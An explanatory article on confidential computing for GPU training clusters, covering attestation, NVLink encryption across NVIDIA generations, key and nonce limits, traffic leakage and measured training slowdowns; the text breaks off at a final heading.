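# Confidential Computing for Multi-GPU Servers and Frontier Training Clusters

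## What does confidential computing protect on one GPU, and what does a training cluster add?

Confidential computing lets someone run a program on a machine that another party controls, while the hardware keeps that party from reading the program's data or altering it unnoticed. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor has to decrypt data before computing on it, and whoever controls the machine can then copy the plaintext (the unencrypted data) out of memory. Confidential computing does this decryption inside a chip package that is hard to open. Chipmakers first built it for ordinary processors (CPUs). NVIDIA brought it to GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, with its Hopper generation and has kept it in the next two, Blackwell and Rubin.

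AI companies care about confidential computing mostly because it can protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers often train models on hardware rented from an operator, such as a cloud provider, and would rather not have to trust all of the operator's administrators. NVIDIA already sells confidential computing that works on one GPU or on one server with eight. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange data, and that data must be protected everywhere it goes.

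### Terms

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, or alter without being detected. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely, including its operating system, inside a CPU's TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key, which a circuit in the CPU's memory controller uses to encrypt data written to the memory chips and decrypt data read back. The hypervisor, the program a cloud provider uses to run many virtual machines on one server, never has that key.

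A confidential GPU needs a confidential virtual machine to hold its driver and feed it data. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential workloads on Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many servers), describes the CPU as the anchor of trust in such a pair. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA relaxed the virtual-machine requirement on 21 October 2026 by launching a version of confidential computing for dedicated servers without virtual machines, aimed at developers of frontier models.

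Attestation lets a remote party check a machine's hardware and software. The hardware signs a report of its identity, firmware and settings, and the remote party compares the report's measurements (cryptographic hashes of the firmware and software) with reference values, the hashes of known-good versions. Passing this check proves that the expected code is running on genuine hardware, but the code may still have bugs.

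Those bugs matter anywhere in the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. "Trusted" here means that the developer has no choice but to trust it. For one confidential GPU, the TCB includes the CPU and its TEE firmware, the guest operating system, NVIDIA's driver, and the GPU with its own firmware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

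### One batch through one GPU

Suppose a developer wants to push one batch of training text through a rented H100, a Hopper GPU.

When the GPU boots, a small security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before the firmware can run, and the hardware then blocks any change to it until the next reset. Confidential mode also raises a firewall to restrict the host's access to the GPU's control registers and memory, which the host can normally read over PCI Express (PCIe), the bus that connects the two. Gu's team scanned the H100's register space with the firewall up, and 99.78% of the reads returned zero. The scan also found 1,042 fields, or 0.02%, that returned values, and nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of them do. Much of what outsiders know about this system comes from work like theirs, since NVIDIA has published little beyond overviews and patents.

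Next, the driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on keys using SPDM, an open standard that lets a computer identify a device and open an encrypted session with it. SPDM's key agreement is based on a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends the other a public value and both can then compute the same secret, while an eavesdropper who sees both values cannot. All later keys come from that secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them on an H100, of which 32 belong to the engines that copy data in and out.

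A shared secret is useless if the GPU is an impostor, so the next step is attestation, which checks that the GPU is genuine. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into every GPU at the factory. At boot, the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, which signs attestation reports. The verifier traces the certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks with an online NVIDIA service that none has been revoked, and compares the report's measurements with the reference values for that driver and firmware version. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU fails. Programs can run on the GPU only after it passes, and secrets should be sent only then. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a verification service checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's, and the keys that decrypt a model go into the virtual machine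 afterwards. A service called a key broker holds these keys and releases them only to machines that pass.

The decrypted batch is in the virtual machine's private memory, which the GPU cannot access because the CPU blocks all outside devices. The driver software therefore encrypts the batch with AES-GCM and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, an unprotected area of memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the operator can all access. The GPU's copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks it for tampering, decrypts it and writes the plaintext to a protected region of GPU memory.

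AES-GCM is the standard cipher mode for protecting data in transit. It encrypts the data and computes a short tag from the ciphertext and the key. If anyone flips a bit in transit, the receiver computes a different tag and decryption fails. Each message also uses a fresh counter value, which both ends track separately, so if an attacker records a valid message and resends it later, decryption fails.

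Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured this path at about 10 gigabytes per second on a Blackwell B200 GPU. Adding CPU threads did not help, because a single core does the encryption for each GPU. That speed is enough for a batch of text, which is tiny.

The GPU then computes on plaintext. There is no practical way to avoid this, and NVIDIA accepts it because the GPU's main memory sits inside the same sealed package as the processor. On the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the package, NVIDIA encrypts the traffic to them. Results leave the way the batch came in, encrypted through the bounce buffer. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory.

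Gu's team found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves their headers in plaintext in shared memory. An operator can therefore see when calls happen, and could reorder, repeat or drop some of them by editing the queue's read and write pointers. This doesn't expose weights, but "cannot read or alter" slightly overstates the product's protection. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA.

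Two PCIe standards, TDISP and IDE, would together remove the need for the bounce buffer. TDISP lets a device join a TEE and then read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. IDE encrypts the PCIe link in hardware, so the CPU cores no longer have to. Both the CPU and the GPU must support these standards, and any PCIe switch in between must pass the encrypted traffic through. Sources differ on how far along this is. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA's white paper, lists it as an alternative for Blackwell in one place and as a future feature in another. Based on a later driver's release notes, Gu and colleagues found only bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, with initial support for link encryption reaching Linux in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid still did not have it on their machines that June.

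### Whom the design is meant to stop

The adversary is the operator, or anyone who has taken over the operator's machines. Nertney and Mandakolathur's threat model covers software and cryptographic attacks, attempts to roll software back to an older version, replays of old data, and "basic" physical attacks such as clipping a probe onto the PCIe or memory bus. The GPU also sends only health readings to the controller that technicians use to service a server remotely, and NVIDIA turns off the performance counters that could hint at what a program is doing.

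The white paper puts sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service out of scope. As an example of a physical attack, Gu and colleagues describe cutting open the chip package to probe the memory inside, which would quite likely destroy the chip. Encryption can't prevent denial of service, because the operator can always cut the power or the network. Such an interruption is a nuisance with one GPU, but it does more harm to a training run in which thousands of GPUs wait for one another.

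### What a cluster adds

Two kinds of network join the GPUs of a cluster. The scale-up network is the very fast one inside a server or rack. In an eight-GPU Hopper server, NVLink connects each GPU to all four NVSwitch chips, which pass data between any two GPUs. The newest racks have much larger scale-up networks. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, one Vera Rubin NVL72 rack forms a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The scale-out network is the InfiniBand or Ethernet that joins servers and racks through network cards and switches.

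The data that crosses these networks depends on how the developer splits the work. In each training step, the model processes a batch layer by layer, producing intermediate results called activations. It then works backwards from its error to compute gradients, which are used to adjust each weight.

Data parallelism gives every GPU a full copy of the weights and a different part of the batch. The copies have to stay identical, so the GPUs send each other their gradients and add them up at every step. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that this requires the whole model to fit on each GPU.

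Tensor parallelism gives each GPU a slice of every weight matrix, so each computes part of every layer's output. At every training step, the GPUs must combine their partial activations at each layer, and the corresponding gradients on the backward pass, which creates heavy traffic. Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Different GPUs hold different experts, so activations travel to the GPU with the right expert and back. Pipeline parallelism puts consecutive groups of layers on different GPUs, and each GPU passes activations forward to the next and gradients back to the previous one. Large runs usually combine several of these methods.

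None of the four sends weights at every step in its basic form. Weights move when a run starts, when it saves its progress, and in variants of data parallelism that spread one copy of the weights over many GPUs. But someone with a starting copy of the model, the training settings and every summed gradient could redo the updates to get the final weights.

The sum itself is an all-reduce, a collective operation (one in which many GPUs take part at once) that leaves every GPU holding the total of all GPUs' values. Lee and colleagues describe the ring version, the default in NVIDIA's communication library for data-parallel training. Say that three GPUs sit in a ring, and each has a gradient of three numbers:

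| | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | GPU 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 100, 200, 300 |
| After step 1 | 1, 2, 303 | 11, 20, 30 | 100, 220, 300 |
| After step 2 | 1, 222, 303 | 11, 20, 333 | 111, 220, 300 |
| After step 3 | 111, 222, 303 | 11, 222, 333 | 111, 220, 333 |
| After step 4 | 111, 222, 333 | 111, 222, 333 | 111, 222, 333 |

In step 1, GPU 0 sends its first number to GPU 1, GPU 1 sends its second to GPU 2, and GPU 2 sends its third to GPU 0. Each receiver adds what it gets to its own number in that position. In step 2, each GPU passes on its partial sum, and the receiver adds again. Each GPU then holds one finished total, with 222 on GPU 0, 333 on GPU 1 and 111 on GPU 2. In steps 3 and 4, the GPUs send the finished totals around the ring, and each receiver overwrites its own number instead of adding to it.

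That took four steps and twelve messages. With *n* GPUs it takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, so eight GPUs need 14 steps and 112 messages for one sum. If the links are untrusted, the sender has to encrypt and tag every message, and the receiver has to check and decrypt it, even when the receiver only forwards the contents to its neighbour. An eavesdropper on unencrypted links would see raw pieces of individual gradients in the first step (the 1, the 20 and the 300) and the finished totals in the last two.

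On a single confidential GPU, plaintext exists inside two chip packages, the CPU's and the GPU's, and so do the session keys. A cluster adds these places:

- The NVLink connections and NVSwitch chips. Hopper's eight-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, leaves this traffic in plaintext. Blackwell encrypts it, which means that GPUs must hold keys for one another. With a separate key for every pair, eight GPUs would need 28 and a rack of 72 would need 2,556.
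- The CPU of every server on the path between two GPUs. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the usual direct transfer between GPU memory and a network card. Gradients and activations bound for another server go through the confidential virtual machine instead, which needs keys for the network as well as for its GPUs.
- The network cards, if they do the encrypting. A card that encrypts has the keys and sees the plaintext.
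- The cables and switches of the scale-out network, for anything the endpoints send unencrypted.
- Switches that add up gradients in transit to save time, since a switch normally has to read numbers to add them.
- Shared storage for the training data and for checkpoints, the saved copies of weights and optimizer state from which a run can resume. Every server that reads or writes these files in the clear needs a key to them.
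- The thousands of virtual machines to which a key broker hands the same key. An attacker needs to break only one.
- Logs, crash dumps and profiler traces, which engineers collect from all the machines in one place to find out why a run has gone wrong.

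## How is traffic between GPUs in one server or rack encrypted?

NVIDIA's last three GPU generations handle NVLink traffic between GPUs differently. Hopper sends it in plaintext, Blackwell encrypts it among up to eight GPUs, and NVIDIA says Vera Rubin encrypts it across a rack of 72. Most public information about these designs comes from NVIDIA's own manuals, release notes and forum replies. NVIDIA has published even less about the links between GPUs than about the path from CPU to GPU.

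### Hopper: plaintext between GPUs

Protected PCIe gives all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitch chips of a Hopper server to one confidential virtual machine. Data moving between the CPU and a GPU passes through a bounce buffer as ciphertext, as it does with a single GPU, but data moving between GPUs crosses NVLink in plaintext. The switches handle that plaintext, so the developer has to trust them too, and NVIDIA extended attestation to them when it released Protected PCIe. Because the virtual machine controls the switches, an operator can't simply reprogram them to copy traffic elsewhere.

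In the same announcement, NVIDIA said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance, which suggests an earlier version did encrypt the links. A customer on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, had heard that the encryption was very slow.

Another customer asked, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, whether a physical attack could expose the data on NVLink. NVIDIA said yes, and described Protected PCIe as "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security", made to meet customer demand. It also gave three reasons, some stronger than others, why an attack would be hard in practice.

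One reason is that NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker would struggle to get a protocol analyser, which records and decodes traffic on a bus. That would stop a thief with an ordinary budget. But the operator might be a large company, or a government pressuring one, and such an operator can buy its own Hopper server, send known data across the links and work out the format from the signals. Proprietary designs also tend to become known over time. *NVBleed* (2025), a study of attacks through NVLink, partially reverse-engineers two older generations, though it examines how the links leak information and does not decode their signals.

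NVIDIA also pointed out in its reply that the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to insert a monitor. The GPUs and switches in these servers share one board, and cutting into its wiring is delicate work. But the operator owns the board and can take its time modifying it before the developer rents the machine. Attestation wouldn't reveal the change, because it measures firmware and settings, and a modified board can carry genuine chips.

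Finally, the monitor might slow the link or corrupt data by disturbing the signal, and the developer might notice. This is the weakest of the three because links in a large cluster also degrade for ordinary reasons, and the developer would have to rely on the operator to inspect the hardware.

Tapping a Hopper server takes skill, equipment and time, and an attacker must repeat the work for each server they want to listen to. This protects fairly well against a rogue technician but poorly against an operator determined to steal a model, who needs to tap only the right few servers. An attacker who can insert a device into an unencrypted link could also change the gradients passing through it, because the data carries no cryptographic tag that would reveal the change.

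Protected PCIe also can't be extended to larger machines, because NVIDIA supports it only on air-cooled servers with exactly eight GPUs and four switches (NVIDIA, 2025, August release notes for the 580 driver).

### Blackwell: encryption hardware on the links

NVIDIA said on the forum that Blackwell performs better because its NVLink has cryptography hardware that encrypts and decrypts at or near the speed of the link. Each Blackwell GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, or 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. Asad and Grunseid found that one CPU core can encrypt at most about 13.9 gigabytes per second, so encrypting a single GPU's outgoing traffic would take about 65 cores.

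Hopper also has encryption circuits, but they are in the copy engines that move data to and from the CPU. A GPU's compute cores can also read and write another GPU's memory without a copy engine. Asad and Grunseid tested both kinds of transfer on Blackwell and found that confidential mode reduced bandwidth by about 11% with copy engines and 18% with the compute cores. These losses are consistent with encryption at the NVLink ports, which all of this traffic has to pass through.

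The hardware for NVLink encryption was ready well before the software. In the white paper's August 2025 edition, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs join one confidential virtual machine with NVLink encrypted. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month allow only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine and call the limit temporary. NVIDIA's operations guide from that November (NVIDIA, 2025) still covered only two modes, single-GPU and Protected PCIe. On the forum, a customer complained that NVLink didn't show up in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and NVIDIA promised the feature in an upcoming release. A later post in the thread confirms that eight-GPU B200 systems were running with full NVLink encryption on the 590 driver.

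Those posts are undated, but *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) records a revision for Blackwell on 7 January 2026, so driver support probably arrived around the turn of the year. NVIDIA has since listed the B200 and B300 servers as supporting up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption. It ran its own tests on the 595 driver.

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software require every GPU in the server to be in confidential mode. In multi-GPU use, the GPUs must also all belong to a single virtual machine, so two customers can't each take four of a server's eight GPUs.

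### Vera Rubin: a whole rack

Blackwell GPUs also come in racks of 72 that share one NVLink network, but the multi-GPU confidential mode supports at most eight. One likely reason is that the mode requires an Intel or AMD processor with a TEE, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, while the Blackwell rack uses NVIDIA's own Grace CPUs.

NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026. According to VentureBeat, it is the first platform to offer rack-scale confidential computing, and it encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the entire NVLink network. NVIDIA says the protection also covers GPU execution, memory and registers. TechEDT's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* repeats the claim about encrypted interconnects and mentions hardware attestation. These claims all come from NVIDIA's own announcements, and none of the sources specifies the cipher,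 the number of keys or the format of an encrypted packet.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs matters more in a rack than in a single server. In a rack, NVLink runs between trays through connectors and copper cables, so an attacker can reach it without cutting into a circuit board.

### Keys, counters and tags

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe 256-bit AES-GCM encryption on all paths into and out of the GPU. NVLink is one of these paths, so Blackwell presumably uses AES-GCM there too, although they don't describe NVLink encryption separately.

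Two GPUs need a shared key before they can exchange encrypted traffic. In an eight-GPU server, the driver inside the confidential virtual machine already has an authenticated, encrypted session with each GPU. The simplest scheme would be for the driver to generate the link keys and send them through those sessions. The GPUs could also run a key exchange among themselves, with the driver confirming each GPU's identity to the others. NVIDIA doesn't document which it uses. Sharing keys across a rack is harder because the rack holds many servers, each with its own operating system, and a driver in one server has no session with the GPUs in another. The servers would have to verify one another before their GPUs could share keys.

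Each packet also needs a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. (NVIDIA calls it an initialisation vector, or IV.) AES-GCM feeds the key and nonce into AES to produce a stream of random-looking bits, then XORs the stream with the data. XOR outputs 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, so if the stream is 0110, the data 1010 becomes 1100.

If a second packet, 0011, reuses that nonce, it is encrypted with the same stream and becomes 0101. An eavesdropper can XOR the two ciphertexts, 1100 and 0101, to cancel the stream and get 1001, the XOR of the two original packets. An eavesdropper who knows one of the packets, perhaps because it was all zeros, can then compute the other. A repeated nonce also leaks information about the secret value used to compute the authentication tags, and an attacker who recovers that value can forge packets.

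Senders usually avoid repeating a nonce by using a counter, with 1 for the first packet, 2 for the next, and so on. If both GPUs in a pair used the same key and started from 1, their first packets would use the same nonce, so each direction needs its own key or its own range of nonces. Eight GPUs have 56 one-way streams between them, and 72 GPUs have 5,112.

Counting packets also prevents replays, as it does between the CPU and a GPU, if the receiver tracks which number should come next. Over NVLink, two GPUs can send data to each other through several switches at once, so packets on different routes may arrive out of order. The design therefore needs either a separate count for each route, or a number sent with each packet and a receiver that rejects any number it has already accepted.

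A full AES-GCM authentication tag is 16 bytes, which would add about 6% to a 256-byte packet. Sharing one tag across several packets would reduce this overhead, but the receiver would then have to either hold the data until the tag arrived or use it before checking it. NVIDIA hasn't published the size of its NVLink tags or how much data each one covers.

### How long a key lasts

Random nonces are simpler than counters because nobody has to keep count. They would be hopeless on NVLink.

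If packets are 256 bytes, a Blackwell GPU sending at its full speed of 900 gigabytes per second sends about 3.5 billion of them every second. NIST, the US standards agency, allows a key to protect at most 2^32 messages (about 4.3 billion) when nonces are random, to keep the chance of two nonces matching extremely small. Using one key with random nonces, the GPU would reach that limit in 1.2 seconds. After a day, the chance that at least one nonce had repeated would be around 44%.

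Giving each of the seven other GPUs its own key would lengthen the 1.2 seconds to about 8.5, assuming the traffic divides evenly. Rubin shortens the time again because its NVLink is faster. WWT, an NVIDIA partner, reports 3.6 terabytes per second, twice Blackwell's figure.

A counter solves this problem because it doesn't repeat a value until it has used all of them. Designs usually reserve some of the nonce's 96 bits to identify the sender or channel, but even a 64-bit counter would take more than a century to run out.

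| What limits the key | Limit | Blackwell (900 GB/s each way) | Rubin (1,800 GB/s each way) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random nonces | 2^32 packets | 1.2 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 64-bit counter | 2^64 packets | 166 years | 83 years |
| 96-bit counter | 2^96 packets | 710 billion years | 360 billion years |
| Wear on AES itself | 6.4 petabytes | 2 hours | 1 hour |

The limit in the last row comes from AES's 16-byte block size, not from nonces. Under one key, AES never turns two different input blocks into the same output block. Random output would occasionally repeat a block, so the absence of repeats is a faint pattern that becomes easier to detect as ciphertext accumulates. After *q* blocks, an attacker's advantage in telling the ciphertext from random noise is at most about *q*² / 2^129. Keeping that advantage below 2^-32 (one in 4.3 billion), a common target, allows 2^48.5 blocks, or 6.4 petabytes.

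This is a much milder problem than a repeated nonce. If a GPU sent at full speed for a month under one key, the attacker would gain an advantage of about one in 32,000, and only in recognising that the traffic is encrypted. Recovering a gradient would be far harder. It is still sensible to change keys regularly, and a link can do so without stopping. Both ends derive the next key in advance, the sender marks the first packet that uses it, and the receiver briefly keeps the old key to decrypt late packets.

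Accounts conflict on whether NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that it does, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month state that neither Protected PCIe nor Blackwell's single-GPU mode supports key rotation. In the notes, NVIDIA warns that a sophisticated attacker could collect ciphertext and try to break it or the key, and refers users to research on key wear. The warning concerns traffic between CPU and GPU, which is much slower than traffic between GPUs. At 10 gigabytes per second, it takes about a week to reach the 6.4-petabyte limit. To get new keys in Protected PCIe, the developer has to shut down the virtual machine and launch it again, so staying under the limit would mean interrupting a long training run every week. NVIDIA doesn't document a rotation schedule for Blackwell's NVLink keys.

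According to the notes, each copy engine on an H100 uses a 96-bit counter as its nonce, and in Protected PCIe mode the application crashes when the nonces run out. A full 96-bit counter would never run out in practice, so NVIDIA must be counting with fewer bits or reserving large ranges at a time.

According to NVIDIA's operations guide, once the driver exits and its keys are gone, the GPU won't open a new session until a reset has wiped it. An attacker therefore can't relaunch the driver to make the GPU restart its counters under an old key.

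### Where the encryption ends

A switch needs a packet's destination but not its contents, so the GPUs can do the encryption and decryption. The switches then carry ciphertext, and a compromised switch can delay or drop packets but can't read their contents. If each cable is encrypted separately instead, every switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again, so the switch chips and their firmware become part of the TCB.

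NVIDIA doesn't state which design Blackwell uses. According to the white paper, everything leaving the GPU is encrypted, but this doesn't establish where it is decrypted. NVIDIA's description of the Blackwell superchip mentions "inline protection over NVLink", which is compatible with both designs.

Indirect evidence favours encryption from GPU to GPU. On Hopper, the switches belong to the confidential virtual machine and attestation covers them. For Blackwell, NVIDIA describes attestation evidence from the GPUs and the CPU but does not mention switches. Setup instructions for Blackwell servers from Targon, a cloud provider, install the software that configures the NVSwitch network (the fabric manager) on the operator's host. It would be strange for NVIDIA to encrypt the links and then expose the plaintext to switches that the operator manages.

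Confidential mode and Protected PCIe both block multicast, in which a switch copies one packet to several GPUs. Protected PCIe doesn't encrypt NVLink, so there must be some reason for the restriction other than encryption, at least on Hopper. The restriction therefore doesn't show that confidential mode encrypts each packet for one recipient, even though a switch couldn't usefully copy such a packet.

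Encryption on Blackwell probably ends at the GPUs, but a developer who needs to be certain would have to ask NVIDIA. The evidence for Vera Rubin is weaker, because a "unified security domain" that includes the interconnects could mean either that the switches carry ciphertext or that they are trusted to handle plaintext.

### Links from other companies

AMD, Intel and others are developing Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink) as a competitor to NVLink. The UALink Consortium published version 1.0 of the specification in April 2025, for networks of up to 1,024 accelerators. Its security layer, UALinkSec, encrypts and authenticates traffic between accelerators and is meant to work with TEEs on the host CPU, including Intel TDX and AMD SEV. Chips from different manufacturers must interoperate, so the packet format can't be a trade secret as NVLink's is, and outsiders can review the design. This doesn't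 guarantee that any particular chip implements the security layer correctly, or at all.

Google and AWS make their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, design the links between them, and run the data centres that house them. Encrypting those links would protect a customer from a dishonest technician or an intruder, but the operator would also be signing the attestation reports meant to let customers check on it. NVIDIA is usually a different company from the cloud provider that rents out its GPUs.

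### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides the content of traffic between GPUs but not its volume, timing or destination, and these reveal quite a lot because training traffic is so regular.

Suppose eight GPUs split every layer of a model by tensor parallelism and process 8 sequences of 4,096 tokens at a time, with each token represented by 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes each. The activations to be summed come to 8 × 4,096 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 537 megabytes. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends 14 pieces of one-eighth that size, about 940 megabytes in all. An eavesdropper who sees this burst 160 times in each forward pass could guess that the model has 80 layers, because the standard method needs two sums per layer. The burst's size reveals only the product of batch size, sequence length and model width, but developers tend to choose round numbers for all three, which narrows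 the options.

Expert parallelism may reveal more, because the training text determines which expert handles each token and therefore how much data flows between particular GPUs. Most of that detail averages out over the thousands of tokens in a batch, but lasting imbalances between experts would remain visible.

*NVBleed* shows that an attacker can use NVLink activity to recognise which application is running on a victim's GPU, and even which 3D character it is rendering. The experiments used the first two generations of NVLink, without encryption. In some, the attacker ran code in the same virtual machine as the victim, but the study also found leakage between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud and used it to attack the rendering program. On a confidential Blackwell server, one developer has all eight GPUs, so there should be no other customer on the server to run such code.

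NVIDIA turns off performance counters in confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid found that it also restricts fine-grained timers to prevent leaks through timing. These measures limit what someone can learn from the GPU itself, but they don't stop the operator from putting a probe on a cable. An operator that runs the fabric manager may also be able to read traffic counts from the switches without a probe.

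None of this exposes the weights, but it could reveal a model's rough size and architecture, which some developers guard closely. It would also show an operator when a run had started, stalled or changed phase. The standard defence is padding, in which the GPUs send dummy packets so that every link always looks equally busy. NVIDIA doesn't describe doing this on NVLink. Padding would use power on idle links and delay real data on busy ones.

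## How much does encrypting GPU-to-GPU traffic slow training?

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance for inference (running a finished model) in confidential mode. In its tests of a large language model on an eight-GPU B300 server, throughput fell by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and prompt length. NVIDIA has published no such figures for training, but three outside groups have reported slowdowns ranging from 11% to more than 80-fold.

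Here, a 13% slowdown means that each training step takes 13% longer. The GPUs then do about 12% less work per hour, and some published figures use that measure instead.

### An emulation from before the driver existed

NVIDIA hadn't released a driver that allowed data-parallel training on several confidential GPUs, so Lee and colleagues emulated it to measure the slowdown. They wrote their own encryption code, which ran on the GPUs' general compute cores and processed every message that one GPU sent another. On four GPUs, training steps took 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. On eight GPUs, they took 16 times as long on average and 81.8 times as long for GPT-2-XL.

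Lee and colleagues checked their emulation against a real H100 in confidential mode. Training times agreed to within 16% for image models and 1.3% on average for language models. But they used only one GPU, so the check couldn't show whether the emulated GPU-to-GPU encryption was realistic.

The slowdowns were so large because of how the training software packs its messages. PyTorch, the library used in the experiments, collects gradients in a buffer called a bucket and launches an all-reduce to sum them across GPUs whenever the bucket fills. This lets the GPUs communicate while they are still computing the remaining gradients. One training step launched 142 all-reduces for GPT-2-XL and five for the small image model ResNet-50.

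In a ring all-reduce across *n* GPUs, each GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another at each of the 2(*n* − 1) steps, for a total of 4(*n* − 1) cryptographic operations. A training step with *k* all-reduces requires 4*k*(*n* − 1) operations per GPU. For GPT-2-XL, where *k* = 142, each GPU performs 1,704 operations per training step with four GPUs and 3,976 with eight.

Lee and colleagues then made the buckets about ten times bigger, which cut the number of transfers per step from more than 140 to nine. Each transfer took only 1.6 times as long to encrypt and check, so the total encryption time fell by 90%. GPT-2-XL still took 1.62 times as long as normal to train on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four. With a variant of data parallelism that spreads one copy of the weights over the GPUs, training was 21% slower than normal on two GPUs.

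Overhead grew only 1.6 times when the data grew tenfold, so the overhead of their code depended mostly on the number of messages. With dedicated encryption hardware on a link, overhead depends mostly on the number of bytes, which grows much more slowly than the number of messages as GPUs are added. If the gradients have total size *S*, a ring of *n* GPUs cuts them into *n* pieces and each GPU sends 2(*n* − 1) of them, for a total of 2*S*(*n* − 1)/*n*, which is always less than 2*S*.

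| GPUs in the ring | Cryptographic operations per GPU, per all-reduce | Data each GPU sends, as a multiple of the gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 28 | 1.75 |
| 72 | 284 | 1.97 |

Going from eight GPUs to 72 multiplies the operations by ten but adds only 13% to the data.

The emulation's 41.6 figure reflects software encryption with small buckets, so it doesn't predict the slowdown on Blackwell, which encrypts in hardware. For a while, nobody outside NVIDIA could get a better estimate. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a comparison of CPU and GPU TEEs, no cloud provider yet offered Blackwell in a confidential configuration, which made the overhead of its NVLink encryption hard to evaluate. The emulation was also the only earlier multi-GPU study Verma and Drean could find before running their own tests for *How does NVIDIA Confidential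 Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026).

### How communication turns into a slowdown

Encryption barely affects the arithmetic inside a GPU, so the cost depends on how long the GPUs spend communicating. Say that without encryption they spend a fraction *f* of each step waiting for communication, and that encryption makes this communication take *r* times as long. A step that used to last 1 unit of time now lasts (1 − *f*) + *fr*, which gives

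slowdown = *f* × (*r* − 1).

If the GPUs wait for communication 20% of the time and encryption cuts bandwidth by 18%, then *r* is 1/0.82, or 1.22, and the step takes about 4.4% longer. The 20% includes only waiting time because a transfer that overlaps with computation can get somewhat slower without lengthening the step.

Without encryption, communication took at most 2.6% of a GPT-2-XL training step in Lee's experiments. An 18% loss of bandwidth would therefore slow each step by about 0.6%. By the same calculation, a 41.6-fold slowdown would require communication to take more than 1,500 times as long.

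Under this formula, the slowdown can't exceed *r* − 1, however much the GPUs communicate, because the fraction *f* can't exceed 1.

### Measurements on real Blackwell servers

Asad and Grunseid, who work at a confidential-AI company, tested eight B200s with working NVLink encryption. They ran every test twice on the same machine and disks, changing only whether the GPUs were in confidential mode and whether the virtual machine was confidential.

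They trained two of the company's own models. The dense model, which uses every weight to process every token, has 41 billion weights, split over the eight GPUs by tensor parallelism. In bf16, which stores each number in two bytes, a training step slowed from 13.95 seconds to 15.8 (13%). In FP8, which does much of the arithmetic with one-byte numbers, it slowed from 14.5 seconds to 18.0 (24%). A step of the other model, a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights split by expert parallelism, slowed from 2.16 seconds to 2.40 (11%).

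Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Their bandwidth tests can be used to check this, but the results table understates the losses. It lists a 10% loss for all-reduce, but the bandwidths beside it fall from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a loss of 16%. It also lists 10% for all-to-all, the operation that sends tokens to their experts, but the bandwidths fall from 149 to 130 gigabytes per second, a loss of 13%.

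The mistake matters because a 10% loss of bandwidth could not produce a 13% slowdown. Communication would take 11% longer, so training could slow by at most 11%. With the corrected all-reduce figure, communication takes 18.6% longer, and a 13% slowdown would require the dense model to spend about 70% of each step waiting for all-reduces. The share would be about 60% with the largest bandwidth loss in any of the tests, which was 18% for transfers by the GPU's compute cores.

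That is high but plausible. Splitting a 41-billion-weight model eight ways by tensor parallelism creates a lot of traffic, and the reported speed of 627 trillion operations per second, presumably per GPU, is only a little over a quarter of what a B200 can do in bf16. Even without encryption, the GPUs were not computing for much of the step, though communication may not account for all of that time.

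Lost bandwidth alone can't explain the FP8 run's 24% slowdown. The worst measured loss makes communication take 22% longer, so even a model that did nothing except communicate would slow down by only 22%.

### The cost of each message

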